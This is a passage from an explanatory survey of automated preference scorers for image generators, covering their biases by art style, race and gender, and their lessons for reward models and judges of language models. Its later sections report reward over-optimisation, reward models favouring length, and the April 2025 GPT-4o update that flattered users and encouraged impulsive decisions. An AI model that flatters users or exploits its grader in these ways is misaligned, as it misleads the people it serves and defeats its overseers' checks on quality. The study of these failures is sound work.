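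| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward western and Japanese art, but acknowledge that the predictor's higher scores for flat, figurative pictures may be part of the explanation. The table suggests that they are a large part. European sculpture and decorative arts score almost the same as the department for Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and the images in both are largely photographs of objects. The medieval and the Greek and Roman departments also have no image at 6.5 or above. Separating the effect of culture from that of medium would require comparing works in the same medium, such as Islamic manuscript paintings and European paintings.

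WikiArt is better suited to questions of style because it consists mainly of flat pictures, mostly by western artists. The median score was 5.97 for cityscapes, 5.90 for portraits and 5.87 for landscapes, compared with 4.94 for abstract paintings. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Only one of Pablo Picasso's 762 works reached 6.5, and none by Salvador Dalí or Andy Warhol did.

By contrast, 376 of 384 pictures by Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two French painters of city streets, scored 6.5 or higher. These pictures may account for many of the high-scoring cityscapes. If WikiArt classes them all as cityscapes, removing them lowers the share of cityscapes that score at least 6.5 from 11.7% to 3.9%, below the 4.9% for portraits.

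The predictor may also be biased against dark subjects. Taylor and colleagues point out that competition photographs on negative themes such as fear tended to receive lower ratings. The predictor was trained on those ratings without being given the theme, so a good photograph of something frightening would have affected its training in much the same way as a mediocre photograph of something pleasant.

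### How a cutoff turns a lean into an absence

Low-scoring styles still appear in the results when a lab only uses scores to compare images, but a lab that filters training data by score discards every image below the cutoff. A moderate difference in average score between two styles can therefore lead the lab to discard nearly all of the lower-scoring one.

Suppose realist paintings score 5.5 on average and abstract paintings score 5.0, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5.

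| Cutoff | Realist paintings kept | Abstract paintings kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 84% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 6.0 | 16% | 2.3% | 7 |
| 6.5 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 17 |

The half-point bias is the same in every row, but its effect grows with the cutoff. A cutoff of 6.5 would probably remove every painting in a collection of 500 abstract ones. A generator trained on the remaining images would have almost no abstract paintings to learn from, and users couldn't make up for that with prompts.

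The strictest published subset of LAION's aesthetic data uses this cutoff and keeps about 625,000 of 1.2 billion images, or one in 1,900. Researchers often use it to fine-tune generators that have already trained on broader data, which limits what is lost. The cutoff of 5.0 used for the first Stable Diffusion and for MONET is less strict, but it would still discard at least half the images in 15 of the Met's 19 departments.

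### The case for general taste

A score for average taste is a useful default because a generator has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. Most users don't ask for ugliness, and someone who types only "a train at a station" will probably be happier with a clear, well-lit picture than with a murky one. People preferred images chosen by PickScore to ordinary outputs.

It also seems unfair to fault the scorers for judging art poorly, because their developers set out to predict which image people would choose. Guo and colleagues agree that the scorers' behaviour is not a technical failure. Their test measures which image fits the caption, not which one people would pick after reading it. If most people would still pick the clean image, HPSv3's scores could predict their choices accurately and still be the wrong thing to optimise.

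Guo and colleagues accept general taste as a default and object only when it overrides an explicit request. They answer two objections. The first is that they are defending technical flaws. They reply that, of the qualities they tested, only lack of clarity might count as one, and that photographers often use even blur on purpose. The second is that a product should please the majority. They reply that a generator can serve both the majority and users who want something else, and cite Nano Banana and GPT-Image as examples. The second reply is persuasive when the user spells out the request, because following it doesn't affect other users.

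They also make a more speculative argument, which they call reversed alignment. If a generator keeps returning polished images, users may come to accept that style as correct, and their later choices then train the next scorer. This could happen, but they tested scorers and generators, not changes in people's taste.

Two other papers question whether current taste is the right target. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that aesthetic value is a case where we don't want AI fully aligned with human values. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that a scorer trained on Parisian taste of the 1860s would have ranked Édouard Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. A scorer can therefore predict current taste correctly and still miss what later generations value. The example doesn't help a developer identify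 pictures that will be valued later, since most pictures that people dislike at first never become famous.

### Averaging different tastes

Krea, a company that makes image generators, objected to averaged taste on practical grounds when it released FLUX.1 Krea in 2025. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes its argument. Data from more people helps with anatomy, legible text and fit with the prompt, because these have right answers. For aesthetics, the team argues, mixing tastes is "almost adversarial". A generator trained on the choices of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings will satisfy neither.

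Averaging people's preferences favours a bland compromise if they like the compromise enough. Suppose two users choose between images according to a Bradley-Terry model. The first scores fashion photography 2 and minimalist drawing 0, the second does the reverse, and both score a blend of the two styles 1.5. When the blend is compared with a fashion photograph, the first user picks the blend 38% of the time and the second picks it 82% of the time, for an average of 60%. By symmetry, the blend also wins 60% of the time against a drawing. A scorer trained on these choices ranks the blend first, although it is neither user's favourite. If both users score the blend only 0.5, it wins 40% of the time and the scorer ranks it last.

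The blend in the first case isn't a bad result if one image has to serve everyone. But a generator makes a separate image for each user, so it could give both users their favourites.

Krea's own model, FLUX.1 Krea, followed requests for unattractive images better than any other FLUX version in the tests by Guo and colleagues. It also started from a rawer version of FLUX and had only light preference training, so its success may not come from the choice of a single taste. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement from FLUX's developer, calls the model "opinionated" but also reports that it beat earlier open models in human preference tests, so a distinctive style can evidently still win votes from people with varied tastes.

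The team found the LAION predictor biased toward blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images, but useful for removing bad images. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe applying this to the company's next generator. They used aesthetic scores only to drop extremely poor images, and never to show the generator high-scoring images more often in training. They also argue that an unattractive image can be valuable training data if its caption describes it accurately, because a generator that has learned what blur looks like can produce it or avoid it on request.

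This policy avoids the high cutoffs that do the most damage, though a low cutoff can still remove unusual art if the scorer rates it very badly. Krea also has a commercial reason to stress variety, since it markets the new model as an alternative to generators that default to something "polished, safe, and nice" (Krea, 2026). The technical report doesn't isolate the filtering policy's contribution.

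### What separate or personal scores could solve

A scorer with separate criteria could be adjusted for some of these requests. With VisionReward, for example, a developer could change the weights of the yes-or-no questions to suit the prompt. Suppose bright lighting adds 0.4 points and sharpness adds 0.3, so a bright, sharp image scores 0.7 points higher than a dark, blurred one. If the user asks for darkness and blur, making both weights negative puts the dark, blurred image ahead by 0.7 points.

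Something still has to read the prompt and decide which weights to reverse. The questions also have to cover what the user wants. A list written to detect faults may not distinguish skilful blur from camera shake, because both images get the same "no" for sharpness. MPS takes a criterion as input but was right on only 70.6% of the pairs with rewritten captions, so separate criteria don't guarantee that a scorer will follow an unusual request.

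A personal scorer can learn from someone's past choices that they like abstract painting, and stop penalising it for them. But those choices could mislead the scorer when the person wants something out of character. Someone who nearly always picks sunny landscapes may need a bleak image for a leaflet about grief, and the scorer can learn this only from the prompt.

Checklists written for each prompt, like those that Ban and colleagues used in training, fit such requests better because they can include a question such as "Is the face angry?" If a developer adds a preference score to the checklist score, a large enough bonus for a smile can outweigh a "no" to that question. It would be safer to first discard the images that fail the checklist and use the preference score only to rank the rest.

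Even that ranking would favour the least blurred of the blurred photographs if the scorer learned from general taste. To learn which one is best, it would need choices from people who wanted a blurred photograph.

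## Do scores depend on the race and gender of the people shown?

A prompt such as "photo of a doctor" leaves the doctor's race and gender open. If a scorer measured only image quality and fit with the prompt, equally good pictures of different doctors would get about the same score. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this by raising an image's score and tracking how the person in it changed, and by comparing the scores of existing images that differ mainly in race or gender.

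### Pushing an image toward a higher score

The first experiment adjusts the starting noise and leaves the generator unchanged. The method comes from *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024), where it was designed to improve images without retraining. It uses fast generators that turn noise into an image in one step, here SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD.

1. The generator makes an image from the prompt and some random noise.
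2. The scorer rates the image.
3. Backpropagation shows how to change each number in the noise to raise the score.
4. The noise moves slightly in that direction, and the generator makes a new image.

As a formula,

new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ × score],

where η is the step size, λ is the weight of the score, and K is a term that keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise. Eyring and colleagues combined four scorers and took about 50 steps, partly to limit reward hacking. Magid and colleagues used one scorer at a time and took 100 steps. This isolates each scorer's effect, but it also pushes harder than the method's designers did.

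Any adjustment of the noise will change some images, so the team also needed a baseline without learned preferences. Their baseline measures only the amount of fine detail in small blocks of the image, much as JPEG compression does. The main text describes raising this detail, while the formula in the supplement lowers it, but neither version was trained on human judgments or images.

### Sexual content

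The prompts in this test named a gender, and most added a race, an everyday activity or both, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". A classifier sorted the images into neutral and three levels of "not safe for work" content, and the team counted the images above neutral.

Raising PickScore increased the share of images with sexual content by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest increase for any combination of scorer and generator was 25 points, for PickScore with PixArt-α. ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor also increased sexual content more for women than for men when used with SD-Turbo.

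Magid and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers can flag some bodies more readily than others. If theirs reacts more strongly to bare skin on women, it would exaggerate the gap. But they also measured the share of the visible person, excluding the face, that is bare skin, which does not depend on anyone's idea of what is indecent. Under PickScore, this share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

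### Changes in race

To test for changes in race, the researchers needed pictures of people from different groups, generated from prompts that didn't mention a group. Fast generators rarely produce such pictures for many occupations. The researchers therefore generated reference images of, say, a Black female doctor, then adjusted the generator's input noise until a prompt that mentioned only a doctor gave a similar picture. They then raised each score from that starting point.

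They used CLIP to infer race from the images. They compared each image with the average portrait of each group in the Chicago Face Database, a set of photographs of people who reported their own race and gender, and gave it the label of the most similar group.

The first three numeric columns show how many images from each group CLIP classed as White afterwards. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the White share of all 1,800 images. That share was 62% at the start.

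| Score raised | Asian to White | Black to White | Latino to White | Average of the three | White share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 76.1% | 90% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 36.2% | 67% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% | 21.0% | 54% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% | 19.9% | 44% |
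| Baseline | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% | 19.6% | 61% |

HPS v2 and ImageReward turned most of the people White. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor did so no more often than the baseline, and they changed many White people to other races, so the White share fell. PickScore had a smaller effect on race, but it still changed the images considerably, since it had the largest effect on sexual content.

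The team also lowered each score to test whether the changes in race came only from the noise drifting back to the generator's default image of a doctor. Non-White starting images were hard to find, making up only 38% of the set instead of the planned three quarters. Raising the HPS v2 score changed 86% of Black people to White and 0.2% of White people to Black, while lowering it changed 24% of Black people to White and 16% of White people to Black. A mere return to the default would not depend so strongly on whether the score went up or down.

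The race labels are weaker evidence because CLIP compares a whole scene with studio portraits, so brighter lighting might change a label when the face has hardly changed. HPS v2 scores bright images higher, which could inflate its figure somewhat, though probably not from 20% to 89%. Human raters could check this by labelling a few hundred of the images.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to other ways of raising a score. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* reports that many non-White faces became White after a face generator was trained on PickScore by backpropagation. With the noise method, this shift had not exceeded the baseline.

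The direction of gender changes also varies between experiments. In Magid and colleagues' experiment, raising the ImageReward score changed more than 39% of women into men, and raising the CLIP score changed more than 26%. *Attractive Faces* used the noise method with HPS v2.1 on 300 pictures of faces, and 61 changed from male to female while 3 changed from female to male.

### Scoring matched images

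In the second part of their study, Magid and colleagues changed no images. They took three existing datasets of matched pictures, in which the same face or scene appears with people of different races and genders, and scored every version under the same prompt. Some prompts named an occupation and others a trait, such as "trustworthy" or "dishonest". For each scorer, dataset and prompt, they fitted the regression

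score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error.

The scores are rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. β₂ is the gap between women's and men's average scores, and β₃ measures how much that gap differs between races. β₁, β₂ and β₃ would all be close to zero if the matching were perfect and the scorer measured only quality.

Scores often differed by gender. On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps were about occupations. Images of women scored higher for "nurse" and "receptionist", and images of men scored higher for "handyman".

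The team also ranked the races within each matched set. HPS v2 and ImageReward put White people first and Asian people last, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". These scorers seem to add a general bonus for White faces rather than associate White people with good qualities. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether an image shows what the prompt describes, ranked White people first for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones.

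Ranks show how consistent a difference is, but not how large. The matching is also imperfect. The researchers acknowledge that some versions differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

*MJ-Bench* (2024), an earlier test, ranked the scorers differently. It measured how evenly six scorers rate occupation images when the person's demographic group changes. On its equality measure, where 100 is best, the aesthetic predictor got 92.1, HPS v2.1 87.6, ImageReward 85.3 and PickScore 81.1. PickScore was the least even, although Magid and colleagues found only small racial differences in its scores. *MJ-Bench* combines all the groups in one figure, so it doesn't show which groups get higher scores.

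### Occupational statistics and image quality

The gender gaps for occupations also correlate with employment data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The more women work in an occupation, the better images of women tend to score for it. Magid and colleagues conclude that the scorers reward conformity to dominant groups as well as quality.

A defender of the scorers could reply that they were trained to do this. If people choosing a picture of a nurse tend to pick a typical-looking nurse, a scorer that predicts their choices must learn what is typical. The data give this reply some support. The gaps were largest for CausalFace, a dataset of faces, where gender is one of the few clues to whether someone is a nurse. They were smaller for SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and surroundings also indicate the occupation.

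But a picture of a male nurse fits the prompt "nurse" completely and is no worse as a picture. Frequencies also can't explain why men's faces scored higher for many occupations in which most workers are women, while the reverse did not occur, or why White people rank first for "dishonest".

Even a scorer that matched real frequencies exactly would distort them in training, because the generator has already learned those frequencies and the scorer's bonus would be added on top. Suppose 80% of people in an occupation are women, the generator already draws women 80% of the time, and the scorer's bonus for women is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. Under the KL penalty with λ = 1, training multiplies each image's probability by exp(score). The odds of drawing a woman rise from 4:1 to 16:1, which raises the share of women to 94%. With λ = 0.5, the share rises to 98%.

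### Captions that mention women

When a developer filters training data by score, a skew like this affects who appears in the data. Taylor and colleagues examined the captions of 1.2 billion images that the LAION aesthetic predictor had scored. They calculated whether each term in a list of identity terms appears more or less often than chance would predict in the captions of images scoring at least 6.5.

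"Woman" and "women" had the strongest positive association with high scores of all the terms. Captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common among the high-scoring images than expected. In the high-scoring set, 15,706 captions mention women, 102 use the word "gay" or "gays", nine use "transgender", and none use "non-binary".

A caption is only a rough guide to who is in a picture. Taylor and colleagues note that captions often don't mention that someone is White, and the word "white" can also describe a wall or a dress. Captions that mention women may also come from different kinds of pictures than captions that mention men, such as fashion photographs and painted portraits. The predictor could favour those kinds of pictures without scoring a woman higher than a man in the same scene.

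### Preference training in video generators

Developers also train video generators on image scorers by scoring individual frames. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes training one video generator on each of three scorers. The researchers requested videos of people doing 42 everyday activities, naming the person's ethnicity but not their gender. Three vision-language models labelled the videos by majority vote and agreed well with human annotators on gender.

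The second column below shows how much higher each scorer rated images of men than images of women, in standard deviations. The third converts the paper's gender index into the share of people shown who were men.

| Training | Scorer's lean toward men | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

Each scorer shifted the generator's output in the direction of that scorer's bias. The generator originally drew mostly men, so two of the three scorers made its output more balanced. Raising HPS v2.1 scores made faces more female, although HPS v2 ranks White men above White women. The difference between the two versions may be part of the reason.

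The ethnicity results are harder to interpret. The paper reports deviations from an equal split, but its figures add up only if the split covers just the groups that appeared, and the number of groups varies between models. Converting the figures on this basis, I get a White share of about 89% before training, 87% after training on HPS v2.0, 93% after HPS v2.1 and 88% after PickScore. Because the generator already drew White people about nine times out of ten, there was little room for the shift that Magid and colleagues saw from more varied starting points.

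HPS v2's racial preference also differs between the two studies. On images that Cai and colleagues made with FLUX, HPS v2.0 rated White people slightly below the average for all groups. The preference for White faces in the other study may therefore depend on the kind of image.

### What causes the differences?

Some of the racial shift may come from the CLIP backbone, since CLIP alone shifted race more than the baseline did. But HPS v2 and PickScore both start from CLIP-H, and one turned 89% of non-White people White while the other turned 21%, so most of that difference must come from their preference training.

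Cai and colleagues showed that preference labels alone can bias a scorer towards one gender. They built 2.94 million pairs of images, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. They then trained two scorers from CLIP on these images, one with labels that always favoured the man and the other with labels that always favoured the woman. Video generators trained with the first scorer showed men 98% of the time, compared with 65% for the second.

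People's own choices are less one-sided than the scorers'. In HPS v2's data, people preferred the man's image to the woman's for 18 of 26 activities, while in Pick-a-Pic they preferred the woman's for 11 of 18. The two scorers lean in the same directions, but 11 of 18 could easily be chance. However, *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar effect from training on Pick-a-Pic, with overly feminised images for neutral prompts.

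HPS v2 and ImageReward both rank Asian faces last, yet both seem to have relied on Chinese-speaking annotators, so annotators favouring people like themselves would not explain the racial rankings. The rankings may instead come from the images the annotators judged. If early generators drew White faces with fewer defects, annotators who cared only about quality would have chosen White faces more often, and a scorer could have learned to reward White faces themselves. None of these studies tests this explanation.

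The prompts and images in PickScore's training set, Pick-a-Pic, are the most likely cause of the scorer's effect on sexual content. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), an audit by some of the same researchers as *Bias at the End of the Score*, examined ten random samples of 1,000 Pick-a-Pic examples. It found pornography, sexualised images of women and girls, and child sexual abuse material, despite the dataset's keyword filter. Even the prompt "An asian woman" had produced sexualised images. Kirstain and colleagues, who built the dataset, had warned that such content could bias the data. Retraining PickScore without these examples and repeating the noise experiment would show how much of the effect they cause.

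Attractiveness could explain some of the changes in gender and age. In *Attractive Faces*, 47 people ranked sets of faces after being told that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only image quality.

The team then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time. Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with scores from PickScore, MPS, HPS v2.1 and HPSv3, but not with scores from CLIP or the aesthetic predictor, which suggests that preference training introduced this correlation. A scorer that rewards conventional attractiveness could make faces younger and more feminine even if it has no separate preference for women. But the editing tool may have changed age and femininity along with attractiveness, so the experiment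 can't fully separate their effects.

Researchers could measure the annotators' influence directly by repeating Cai and colleagues' experiment with real votes. They would show the same image pairs to different groups of people and train a separate scorer on each group's choices.

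## What does this record suggest about automated graders for language models?

Training a language model, like training an image model, produces far more outputs than people could review, so developers use automated graders that take a prompt and an answer and return a score or a verdict. How far the image scorers' record applies to these graders depends on how similar the two are and on whether researchers find the same failures when they look for them in text.

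### Trained reward models and prompted judges

In language-model research, a reward model is a network trained on people's choices between answers. Training uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as ImageReward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this loss as logistic regression on score differences. A reward model's scores, too, can be compared only between answers to the same prompt.

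The other kind of grader is a general-purpose language model that is given instructions for judging and needs no training on people's choices. For example, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini as the judge during training, because it is cheap, and the stronger GPT-5 for most of the checks. Two people also each labelled 120 examples, using the same criteria as the judges, to test whether the judges were right.

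Developers can also give a judge a rubric, with criteria such as correctness or relevance. In the simplest version that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes, the score is a weighted sum of the judge's marks, as in VisionReward.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of grader on about 1,900 prompts. In most of the test, graders had to pick the one correct answer from four, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows some of the results from June 2025.

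| Grader | Kind | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 75.8 | 73.7 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 72.3 | 82.9 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 64.9 | 56.8 | 33.1 |

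Neither the reward models nor the general-purpose judges in this table had a clear lead, whereas general-purpose judges beat the trained image scorers by more than ten points on a benchmark from the same year. Size is one likely reason for the difference. The reward models in the table have 27 and 70 billion parameters, while PickScore and HPS v2 are versions of CLIP, a much smaller model. Today's judges are stronger than any in the table.

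### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimisation in text before the best-known image preference scorers existed. To avoid the cost of human votes, the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

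The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n selection: true gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d(a − b·log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the answers. The constants a and b depend on the reward model: a roughly sets how fast the gain grows at first, and b determines how soon it turns into a loss. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the formula gives the following gains, in standard deviations of the gold score.

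| Candidates (n) | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted later results up to n = 60,000.

They link the two constants to different kinds of error. Random errors in the reward model make the true gain smaller than the score suggests, which lowers a. The reward model's rules break down on answers unlike any in its training data, which raises b. Image scorers show both effects when they overrate the winner of a best-of-100 draw and when their rules break down on pictures more vivid than any an annotator judged.

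Larger reward models had a smaller b, so optimisation against them could go further before it did harm. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model five times as large gained less from optimisation because its answers were better at the start, but it did not over-optimise more. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

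Developers can also train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but this does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits this case, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality.

How far a developer can safely optimise depends on how much preference data went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for this. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence, the achievable true gain grows roughly as

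√min(log M, K).

More optimisation helps until K reaches about log M, after which the data limit further improvement. For best-of-n selection, K is close to log n − 1, so a lab that doubles its comparisons can roughly double n before reaching that limit. The gain is small, because going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises √log M from 3.03 to 3.15, less than 4%.

To test the rule, the team trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-parameter gold grader. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well on noise-free labels and slightly better on noisy ones. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

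All these studies use an automated grader in place of people. The image experiments are less systematic, but some of them include human votes showing that a generator became worse after training on a preference scorer.

### Length, style and authorship

Strong colours raise some image scores, and the best-known equivalent in text is length. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model can learn that longer is always better. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimised models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a length correction to the training objective, but over-optimisation remained and may have become worse.

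Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for other cues of this kind. They used two public collections of conversations, PRISM and Community, in which users ranked the answers they received. For each, they trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of users, so that every pair of answers was in the training data for 20 runs and held out for the other five. A reward model that judges a pair correctly only after training on it has memorised that pair rather than learned a general rule that covers it.

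On unseen pairs, the reward models scored longer and more complex answers higher. They tended to judge an unseen pair correctly when the user had preferred the longer answer, but had to memorise pairs where the user had preferred the shorter one. Similarly, they readily scored answers that did what the user asked higher, but had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal.

PRISM contains answers from 21 language models. The reward model's input did not identify which of them wrote each answer, but authorship was still the strongest predictor of the reward model's performance, presumably because each language model has a recognisable style. The reward model gave higher scores to answers from the language models that people usually preferred, and it often misranked unseen pairs in which a less popular one had written the better answer. An image scorer that has learned to score one generator's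 style highly would make the same mistake.

In both collections, the reward models were also best at learning the pairs on which users had strong preferences, although these were already easy. Verhoeven and colleagues would prefer that the models use that capacity for close and controversial cases. The training loss for PRISM used the strength of each user's preference, which partly explains the effect there, but the effect also appeared in Community, where the loss did not use preference strength.

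The evidence shows only associations. To show that style causes the errors, researchers would have to rewrite answers in another model's style and score them again. The estimates are also noisy because each pair was held out only five times. The main reward model has only one billion parameters, though a reduced version of the experiment with a larger one led to the same conclusions.

Prompted judges also have biases. They may favour one of two answers or images because of the order in which the two are presented. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which studies judges of images, reports that this positional bias persists despite common remedies such as asking the judge to reason first, but that explicit criteria reduce it.

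### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

The clearest public case of a language model trained toward the wrong signal is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

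OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

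For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance toward flattery by 0.4. The candid answer stays ahead by 0.6 after any one change and by 0.2 after any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, although testing each change alone would not have revealed a problem.

The checks before release also failed. OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

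The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, flattery will score well in both training and the trial. An image lab makes a similar mistake when it trains a model using PickScore and checks the result with a scorer trained on the same data.

People disliked the over-saturated images when they saw them, so the scorer had mispredicted their choices. But some users' own ratings may have favoured the flattering answers, in which case even a perfect predictor of those ratings would have favoured them too. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

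It is harder to say how often reward models cause flattery in general. In experiments by Verhoeven and colleagues, measures of flattery contributed little to the reward models' performance. The models did worse on unseen pairs when only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question, so they did not automatically reward such answers. OpenAI, which has the best access to the evidence, has given a plausible explanation but has not published a test that removes one change at a time.

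After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing, where expert testers had given the only warning before release.

### Benchmark scores and usefulness

Developers often choose a grader by its accuracy on a benchmark, so it matters whether accurate graders also pick better answers and train better models. Malik and colleagues tested how well 113 reward models pick answers. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven other tests, which covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other skills, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87.

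Training gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning with 17 reward models to train the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests beforehand. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a version trained directly on preference data. The benchmark could identify poor reward models but not the best of the decent ones. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so their results don't show any damage from over-optimisation later in training.

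Some reward models with top benchmark scores hardly improved the language models trained with them. This happened mainly when the two models had different starting points, such as Llama Instruct for the reward model and the Tulu series for the language model. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning also reduced the benefit. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own language model rather than simply download the highest-scoring one. The effect of an image scorer also depends on the generator. HPS v2, for example, improved one inpainting system but not another.

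A more recent study, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), found no reliable relation even for selection. Its graders score text about images, such as captions and answers to questions. Each grader is a single linear layer on top of a frozen vision-language model, trained to score a real caption above a copy with an error, such as a blue fence where the picture shows a red one. This training doesn't require people to compare answers.

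Two of these graders, trained on different parts of the same data, scored almost the same on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%) but differed more on a test of recognising invented details (72.0% and 78.4%). A developer who looked only at the first benchmark would have missed this difference.

Li and colleagues then had graders choose among 16 candidates for each of 2,500 prompts. A grader's benchmark accuracy did not predict, positively or negatively, the gain from using it. On a set of hard questions, a grader built on a two-billion-parameter model beat the eight-billion version by 3.6 points, though the larger grader was more accurate on the relevant parts of the benchmarks. The gain depended more on the candidates. A simple majority vote beat the graders where the answering model's most common answer was usually right, but the graders beat the vote by 7 to 11 points where the model was often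 confidently wrong.

The team got its best results for captions by retraining a grader on the answering model's successes and mistakes, which an automatic check had labelled. This reduced the share of captions that mention an absent object by 5.1 percentage points. The retrained grader scored 61.5% on a standard benchmark, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of the two graders it outperformed on captions. The same automatic check labelled the training data and measured the results, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of error.

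On benchmark questions about safety and bias, the two-billion-parameter grader scored 99.8% and the eight-billion-parameter one scored 18.7%. Li and colleagues traced the gap to answer length, because the larger grader's scores had the opposite relation to it. The category was therefore measuring the graders' response to length rather than their judgment of safety and bias.

Other evidence is more favourable to benchmarks. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompted judges' benchmark accuracy correlated above 0.9 with their success in best-of-n selection. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* compared several measures of reward models with people's preferences for the language models trained with each one, and accuracy predicted those preferences best.

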